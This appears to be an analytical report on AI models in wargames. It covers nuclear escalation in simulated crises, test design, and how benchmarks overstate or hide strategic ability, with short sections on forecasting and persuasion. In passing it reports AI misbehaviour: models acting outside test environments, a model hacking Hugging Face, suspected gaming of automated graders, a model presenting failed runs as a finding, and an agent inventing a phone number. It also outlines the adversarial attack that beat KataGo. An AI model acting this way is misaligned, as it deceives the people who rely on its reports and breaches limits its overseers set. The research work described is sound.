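Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, though play stopped after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Leaving out games between copies of the same model, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
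| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of these games and in all of the games with a deadline. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

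The win rates are uncertain because the models played so few games. Claude won 8 of 12 overall, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 86% for its true win rate, so it might be slightly worse than its rivals or much better. The intervals for GPT-5.2 are also wide, at 0% to 49% without a deadline and 41% to 93% with one.

The reversal is less likely to be luck. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games and lost six, including all four without a deadline. If the deadline made no difference, the chance that all four would be losses is about 3% (15 of the 495 ways to choose four games from 12). Claude's reversal adds less evidence than it seems to, because half of its games were against GPT-5.2. Claude won all three of those games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

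But the deadline may not have caused the reversal, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one game with a deadline, the briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the player's government, and the briefing said that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about allies' confidence or a rising power. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of time from those of the scenario. To do that, researchers would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

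*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in all 80 games where the players knew that play would last exactly ten periods. When players could communicate, war broke out in 42.5% of games.

Game theory can explain the effect of a known end. Nobody can punish an attack made in the last period, so a player who expects to be attacked then has less reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start. Models may have learned this reasoning from textbooks. The effect is therefore good evidence about how models play games with a known end, but weaker evidence about how they would act in real crises, which seldom have an agreed last day.

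In those 320 games, GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with 96.3% of its games ending in war. In Payne's games without deadlines, the later GPT-5.2 was the most restrained. Both the model versions and the rules differed, so we can't tell which explains the contrast, but it would be unwise to call a company's models peaceful or aggressive based on a single wargame.

### What Payne's rules rewarded

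In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher-valued option on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A territorial lead of five points won the game. Conventional options differed in value by at most 97 points, but a tactical nuclear strike was 350 points above all-out conventional war. A model that conceded while its rival attacked lost ground. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players who relied on those threats had another reason to use one.

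Nuclear strikes destroyed forces on both sides, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose an all-out attack on the same turn. A player who attacked alone could win and had no ruined country to govern afterwards, so Rubel's complaint that wargame players have no "tomorrow" applies especially strongly here.

Accidents also pushed play only toward escalation. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, even a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two cases and tactical strikes in the other.

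The forum post objects that Payne's charts count these accidents as the models' behaviour. Payne discloses the accidents and says that GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out attack, but elsewhere describes it as "willing" to go that far. The objection is sound because a study of what models choose should count only the moves they chose, although accidents can show how models respond to confusion.

### Games with more restraint

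*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis in which AI players control two nuclear powers. In the first, the players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one power, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

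League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the pattern could partly be luck. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned aim at first, and they didn't choose from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six models on four exercises that groups of American students had already played. Three exercises were about international tensions (in the Middle East, the Arctic and around Taiwan), and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. They chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, with Gemini and Claude agreeing most often, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

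Each choice had three to six options, so a player who picked at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The models' agreement in the second round was therefore little better than chance. Knowing how often two groups of students agree when they play the same country would help in judging these rates. If they agree only half the time, 54% is about as much agreement as we could expect from a model.

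The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, but all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. A model's peaceful explanations are therefore weak evidence that it will act peacefully. The students escalated too, to a moderate degree. Because the situation had changed between rounds, a more severe response may sometimes have been reasonable.

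### Four explanations

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, blame the training text. They argue that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats deter. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and what they say there rarely becomes training text.

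This is plausible, and some evidence suggests that models repeat what they have learned from text. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. But training text alone can't explain why the players in their border crisis game found ways out in two versions and used nuclear weapons in the third.

Feedback training is another possible cause. Payne mainly uses it to explain GPT-5.2's restraint, though Panda and Reddie present it as Payne's explanation for escalation. If people reward a model for avoiding harmful answers, it may avoid escalation until defeat looks certain. Rivera and colleagues' results fit this idea, since GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in the games that began peacefully, while the version of GPT-4 without feedback training often did. But that version was also worse at following instructions, and its prompts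 left out the history of past actions. Payne had no access to OpenAI's training details and couldn't test the idea.

League and Dawson suspect that the aims of the game matter most. A player who must settle a dispute on its own terms can't accept a draw, and in Payne's games only one side could win. But aims and rules can't explain everything, because models behaved very differently under the same ones. In Payne's scenario about allies' confidence, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

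Giving models a menu of moves may also affect the results. A third of Payne's options were nuclear, and they appeared on every turn, whereas a model that writes its own moves has to generate the nuclear option itself. But more than a quarter of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, so an option's presence on the menu can't by itself explain why a model chooses it.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Some apparent willingness to use nuclear weapons may therefore be willingness to play a game about them.

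### A test to separate them

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of one model in one crisis, varying only whether the model sets its own aims or receives them, and whether it writes its own moves or chooses from a menu. This gives four kinds of game. Suppose researchers run each kind 100 times and count the games with nuclear use. The following invented results show what different explanations would predict.

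| If escalation depends mainly on | Own aims, own moves | Own aims, menu | Given aims, own moves | Given aims, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | 5 | 10 | 60 | 65 |
| The menu | 5 | 60 | 10 | 65 |
| Aims and menu together | 5 | 10 | 10 | 65 |
| The model's training | 60 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

To measure the effect of aims, the researchers would compare the 200 games with given aims to the 200 without. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect large effects like those in the table. Language models can play 400 games quickly.

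Researchers would need to vary the aim they give the model. League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, so their result could come from having any explicit aim or from having an aggressive one. Researchers could add games in which the aim is to keep the peace without losing territory. If nuclear use fell in those games, the content of the aim would matter more than whether the model had one.

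If the model escalated in all four kinds of game, the researchers would still have to separate the two explanations based on training. They could compare a model before and after feedback training, provided both versions could follow the rules. They could also train one copy on extra writing about ending wars and another on the same amount of unrelated text. Outsiders can't run these tests on most leading models, but they could on models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

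Repeating the test with one model would give a precise answer only about that model, so League and Dawson would test several models later, as part of a larger research programme.

### Can models stand in for people?

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is for studying human judgement under pressure, and models playing each other produce evidence only about models. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's responses and analyse the notes afterwards.

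League and Dawson agree that these games show much more about models than about people. But they expect humans and AI to make more decisions together, and would widen the definition of a wargame to allow any decision-maker. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) makes a similar case. Models are starting to advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear weapons, so it is useful to know what they tend to recommend.

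Much of this disagreement is about what to call the games. Both sides could accept that a game between two models is a reasonable test of an AI adviser but a poor forecast of how two presidents would behave. Even as a test of an adviser, it omits the president's ability to reject the advice.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a language model will ever play like an expert in a matrix game, where players argue for their moves. People bring grudges, loyalties and a sense of what survival means, and they forget things, while models draw on far more information than any official could remember. Cohen also questions whether a model would keep secrets or respect the purpose of a game, and cites the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face.

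Some of these problems look fixable. Payne's program showed each model only its opponent's last five turns and a fading record of major betrayals, so designers can limit what a model remembers, though they would still need to know what real officials forget. Human players also exploit rules, as Prussian officers did in Kriegsspiel. Experts in a wargame also differ from presidents in a war, so a fair test would measure whether a model is a worse substitute for a president than an expert is.

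Even so, the evidence so far supports Cohen's caution. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the models were worst at representing differences between individual players, the ability Cohen cares about most. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and all of them report at least one measured difference.

More capable models may not imitate people better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes recent findings that such models move closer to the choices game theory recommends and further from the choices people make. Changing a model's settings partly reproduced the spread of human choices, but not the reasoning behind them. A model could therefore match the results of past games and still respond to a new crisis in a way that no person would.

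People may also play differently when they know that their opponent is a model. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* describes an experiment in which players choose numbers and try to be closest to a fraction of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all choose the lowest number. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. If a model plays Red in a wargame, Blue's human players may likewise prepare for a more calculating enemy than they would face in a war.

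For some purposes, a model doesn't need to behave like a person. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI to explore where a crisis might get out of control. For example, if a model playing Red sends a false radio order, Colonel Reyes's staff can check whether their procedures would catch it. But if the model uses a nuclear weapon in 95 games out of 100, Reyes shouldn't tell her government that the real enemy is 95% likely to do the same.

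## How can a bounded test overstate an AI's strategic ability?

If an AI agent wins a wargame because of something in the game that has no counterpart in war, its score overstates its strategic ability in a real conflict. This can happen even if the test is honest and the agent doesn't cheat.

### Fleets built for the rulebook

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered an American wargame tournament in which each player designed a space fleet within a fixed budget. Lenat's program, Eurisko, had tried many designs in simulated battles and settled on a large number of slow, heavily armed ships. Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and he won again, partly because his fleet destroyed its own damaged ships, which under the rules would have slowed the whole fleet.

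A real admiral who did this would lose ships that a dockyard could repair, along with many of their crews. The designs suited the rulebook, and they would have suited a real war only where the rulebook matched it. The ability to search a set of rules for weaknesses did carry over from one year to the next. But that ability was only partly the program's, since Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko the rest.

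A model can improve at a test without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure. Agents that learn to fly in an inaccurate simulator have this problem, and so might models that play Payne's nuclear crises, where the more severe move gained territory. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a general cause. A task specified precisely enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough for developers to train a model on.

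### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so it trained on a vast number of positions, but mostly the kinds that strong players produce.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

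Go players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo encircle some of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late, and lost all of it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

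Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo.

KataGo beats the best professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. No single rating can describe all three results. A high average can also hide a disastrous weakness that an enemy could exploit repeatedly after discovering it. For example, an agent that wins 99% of its games against 999 kinds of opponent and 3% against one other kind still averages 98.9% across all 1,000 kinds.

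Few enemies would have the attacker's advantage of playing unlimited games against an opponent that never learned. A general can't practise like this against the real enemy commander. But an enemy who stole a copy of an AI agent could, and Pelrine's games show that a person can then use what the computer found.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including the obvious one of training KataGo against the trick, and trained new attackers against each.

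| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions, chosen by people, that contain the ring pattern | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none stopped the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. These tests are more than two years old, so a newer version of KataGo might do better. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to protect a military agent from surprise, because the defences failed even though Go has fixed rules and perfect information and the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

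### Remembering the scenario

A language model that plays France in May 1940 has read many accounts of what happened next. It can guard the Ardennes without weighing the evidence about where the German tanks will go. Changing the names of the countries may not help if the map and the order of battle are still recognisable.

A model might recognise 30 of the 100 scenarios in a test and win 95% of those, while winning half of the 70 that are new to it. Its overall score would be 63.5% (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50), but 50% would be a better forecast for the next war, which would also be new to it.

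Kapoor and colleagues write that questions from well-known benchmarks often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. The effect on scores varies. When Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic questions to match a popular benchmark, some models did up to 8% worse on them, but the leading models did hardly any worse. OpenAI added new tests for GPT-6 Astra because past exposure might have affected its scores on the old ones.

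Memory can also make a model play worse, as it may have done when France kept invading Russia in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games.

A test can avoid the problem by using a question whose answer nobody has published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded what the agents wrote.

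### When the test supplies the aim

Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 in credit for AI models, and computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Many of the agents' mistakes would also matter in a campaign. They gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, and spent less than half of the credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. A commander who did the same would report a plan's weaknesses more carefully but keep attacking at the wrong crossing.

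Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI agent's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a different model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

Most wargames spare an agent these difficulties. The briefing gives the agent an aim, such as holding a river for three days, and the facts it needs, with little to distract from them. The agent also gets a clear score at the end. In a war, Colonel Reyes might have to ask whether the river is worth holding at all. Ai2's *XYBench*, a set of 8,115 questions, tests a similar kind of questioning on a small scale. In one example, a baker whose frosting won't stay on the cupcakes asks how to thicken it, but the real problem is that the cupcakes haven't cooled enough.

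In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence is the test of the two research papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. That test shows a gap at only one point in time, so it can't show that the gap is growing.

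METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also found a gap. It measures models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of task. But when METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

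*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By OpenAI's ratio, a model estimated to handle 33-hour tasks could handle only one-hour tasks at that success rate inside the company. But the companies' staff may give models different kinds of work or judge success more strictly, so the ratios don't measure overstatement alone.

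Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But in Epoch's November 2026 study, Hong found that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% on hand-graded tasks from Epoch's own work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models' index scores would not have helped a general choose between them, but one model did much better work, at least on Epoch's small set of tasks. The study also gives some reason to doubt that the gap is growing everywhere. The leading models scored 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

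### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop involves money, suppliers, customers and plans that span weeks, and researchers have tested AI agents on both simulated and real shops. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Backlund and Petersson (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one human tested ended with $844. The model's results varied widely, and in some runs its business collapsed.

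In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a slightly newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that this exposed the agent to real customers, inventory and money. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

The simulated customers in Vending-Bench changed how much they bought with price, season and weather, while customers at the real shop could haggle, joke and lie. But these customers were employees of an AI company who enjoyed finding the agent's weak points, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run.

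Both tests have since changed. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of trading and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average. In the second phase of the real shop, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and had to follow set procedures before quoting a price. The shop then stopped losing money in most weeks. Staff could still mislead the agent, which was ready to agree to an onion contract until somebody pointed out that the contract was illegal under American law.

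The simulation therefore overstated how well the early shop would do, but it got the direction of progress right, since newer models did better in both the simulation and the real shop. Better tools and procedures probably explain part of the real shop's improvement, and they would also matter to an army that wanted to use an AI adviser.

### Plans that read well

A language model can write a fluent battle plan with phases, reserves and a discussion of the risks. Readers may take this for good judgement, and another language model may grade it as such.

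*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks of strategic reasoning based on wargames. It drew its 1,208 questions from recorded games on a Chinese wargaming platform and gave them to both people and models.

| What the questions cover | Questions | Top human score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map and the state of the battle | 424 | 79.9 | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
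| Judging an opponent's attitude to risk and reward | 420 | 85.7 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Making a plan | 364 | 92.3 | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do today, and the test's design is more useful here. A language model graded each answer to the planning questions on five qualities, including factual correctness, logical consistency and clarity, with a bonus for innovation. It also compared each answer with a reference answer.

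A clear, consistent plan could therefore earn good marks and still lose if someone played it out. On these questions GPT-4.1 beat the average human participant, who scored 45, but we can't tell how much of its lead came from better plans and how much from better writing.

Yin and colleagues had one model play full games, with fixed rules turning its aims into moves. Across 16 scenarios, it won 63% of its games against the demonstration programs supplied for the Blue side but only 19% against those supplied for Red. This large difference suggests that its score depended heavily on which side it played. The games also didn't test it against an opponent who had studied it, as KataGo's attackers had studied KataGo.

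The word "strategic" in the benchmark's name refers to reasoning about other players. The questions come from battles between small forces, and the scenario sets their aims in advance. The questions leave out strategic decisions in the military sense, such as what to offer an enemy in negotiations.

Automated grading has known weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image by GPT-5.5 that looked right but was faked. A grader could notice this only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes, so an AI grader that can't reliably use the software would miss it. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that an automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Such a grader may be good enough for ordinary work, but its errors become more serious if a model learns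 to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), though that is an impression from use, not a measurement.

Good writing can also hide a basic error from the model itself. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Wargamers would call this a game artifact. An AI adviser that misread an enemy's silence in the same way could persuade a commander that the enemy had run out of ammunition when only a radio had failed.

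### Ability that carries over

Test scores still have some value, because a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on others, including some its developers can't have trained it for.

Scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that, at release, the model scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Someone who knew only one of these scores could have guessed the others quite closely, but not closely enough to rank the model against its nearest rival. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but three points ahead in software.

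GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software company, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while older models in OpenAI's comparison had less favourable conditions. The foundation called the result a real step forward but warned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

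The best evidence comes from work outside any simulator. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the top success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Agents still failed most of the projects, but they improved at a wide range of jobs while their benchmark scores were also rising.

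Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for its reviewers. It succeeded, but it made up a phone number for the review and needed human help once, avoidably, after it forgot where it had stored some login details.

These results give reason to expect that a much more capable model will also plan a campaign better. They are weaker evidence about how it would cope with an enemy. Apple's reviewers and freelance clients may be demanding, but they aren't trying to make the agent fail. Even a superhuman system can lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses, as KataGo did at Go.

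## How can a bounded test hide an AI's strategic ability?

A wargame can also make an AI agent look worse at strategy than it is. For example, the designers may have left out the move the agent would have made, or stopped the agent before it finished planning.

### Five options and a dam

Suppose Colonel Reyes has to hold a river for three days against an enemy who can cross at a northern bridge or a southern ford. Her staff test four AI agents as advisers in a wargame that offers five moves. In the game, keeping a large reserve holds the river 60% of the time, splitting the force evenly 50%, sending everyone to the bridge 30%, sending everyone to the ford 20%, and withdrawing 0%.

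Agent A always chooses the reserve, agent B always splits the force, and agent C does each half of the time. Agent D would ask the operators of an upstream dam to flood the ford, so that Reyes would have to defend only the bridge. That isn't one of the options, so D picks the one closest to its plan and sends everyone to the bridge, but the enemy usually crosses at the ford.

The staff then let the agents write their own moves. A, B and C do what they did before, but D asks for the flood. The umpire gives the dam's operators an 80% chance of agreeing. If they agree, Reyes holds the river 90% of the time. If they refuse, she has lost time and holds it only 40% of the time. D's success rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

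| Agent | Success with the menu | Success with free moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 55% |
| D | 30% | 80% |

D goes from last to first without any change in its ability. It partly deserved to come last, because a good adviser would have noticed that the bridge was a poor choice while the ford was open. But the menu also gave D no chance to show that it was good at finding unlisted moves.

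D's first place also depends on how likely the umpire thinks the operators are to agree. If they agree with probability p, D succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which is above A's 60% only when p is more than 40%. An umpire who put p below 40% would have ranked A first.

Some published tests, such as Solopova and colleagues' exercises, offer only a few options for each choice, so a model with a better idea cannot show it. AI agents have sometimes acted outside their test environments, and AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that one model did so. An agent may therefore be able to do more than a test allows.

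### Too little time, help or memory

Even when a test allows every move, a model can score lower because testers did too little to draw out its ability. A general has maps, a staff and hours to think, while a model in a wargame may have to answer at once, without tools or notes from earlier turns. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test configuration unless the researchers also report how they drew out that ability. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models often fail without tools but succeed when testers give them better support.

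*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI models' performance changes when they are allowed more tokens, or short pieces of text, per attempt. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. They used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, none of which was a wargame. On one set of expert-level questions, published tests typically allow a model about 64,000 tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, about 78 times as many, and let models submit answers repeatedly.

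Larger budgets substantially raised scores on these questions and on tests of mathematics, command-line work and hacking, but had less effect on some other tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. A wargame that limits every model to the same few paragraphs may therefore understate the ability of newer models the most, and make progress between generations look smaller than it is.

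Some of this help would not be available in a war. In one version of the experiment, models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again if it wasn't. Reyes can't retry her defense of the river if it fails, though her staff could try several plans in a simulation before she commits to one.

A test of a single agent can also miss what several agents could do together. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter, independent ones. Independent attempts helped most when the model only had to answer questions, and least when its actions changed a persistent environment, as they would in a campaign. But the agents didn't cooperate across attempts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a team of agents could divide up the work of a headquarters.

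Small changes to an agent's instructions can also affect its score. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested two OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzles whose rules players must discover for themselves. He added an instruction to stop and report any difficulty, and a simple program then told the agent to continue. The program offered no advice about the puzzles, but average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The agents also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

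More experience didn't always help. When Rodionov gave the agents seven practice mazes before the one that counted, GPT-5.5 did worse than it had without them. The newer GPT-5.6-sol did better with practice at one setting and had mixed results at another. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will play its best if they let it remember earlier wargames.

### Refusals and trained caution

Developers train models to refuse some requests. Suppose a model refuses to play 30 of 100 wargames and wins 42 of the other 70. It scores 42% if the testers count refusals as losses and 60% if they leave them out. The 60% could be too high, because the model may have refused the games it was most likely to lose. Testers should report refusals separately so that readers can see both figures.

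When a model agrees to play, it is harder to tell whether a poor result comes from caution or lack of ability. GPT-5.2 won most of its games with deadlines in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, but someone who had seen only its games without deadlines might have called it a weak strategist. Payne's rules also rewarded escalation, so some of the restraint that lost GPT-5.2 territory might have been good judgement in a real crisis.

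How testers frame a question can also change whether a model shows caution, as it did when researchers presented a nuclear strike as a move in a board game. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model's answers to questions may not reliably predict its behavior as an agent. An agent receives different information, acts instead of answering, and sees the results of its actions. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

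Whether to count caution as part of a model's ability depends on who is evaluating the model. An army buying it should want to know how often it refuses, while one that expects to face it may want to know how it would play after an enemy had trained the caution out.

A test can also miss some of a model's behaviour because of the model's aims. League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

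### Forecasting

Most combat games score territory, losses or victory. A player may need to predict what will happen next or keep an ally from leaving, but few games measure these skills separately. Researchers have tested AI on forecasting and persuasion outside wargames.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The result probably wasn't due to one lucky program, because AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the contest was still running, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.

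Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

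Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, but judging AI forecasting by that team would have underestimated the best systems. Choosing the ten best bots may overestimate them, because some may have reached the top partly by luck.

Forecasting skill matters in conflict. Analysts in early 2022 would have gained a lot from a better estimate of whether Kyiv would fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models are probably as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, on a benchmark that draws some of its questions from a database of armed conflict.

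But in these contests somebody else writes the question. An agent that can estimate the chance of a riot behind Reyes's lines may never think to ask about one. Forecasters also struggle with developments that have no precedent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that earlier in the summer top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but it solved one in September.

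A commander also needs forecasts of what will happen if she acts. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead Reyes. Suppose a weakened enemy retreats 80% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time, whatever she does. If she always counterattacks a weak enemy and never a strong one, the correct forecast is an 80% chance of retreat if she counterattacks and 20% if she doesn't. Her counterattacks seem to make a retreat four times as likely, although they have no effect on whether the enemy retreats.

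To find out whether AI can tell these apart, the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change only one thing and play on to see what difference it makes. Nobody can do this with a war, so the game is useful partly because it is bounded. The researchers would still have to show that an agent's causal forecasts are as good outside the game.

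### Persuasion

In *Freeciv* or on a map table, a player usually can't win by changing a real person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this skill in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

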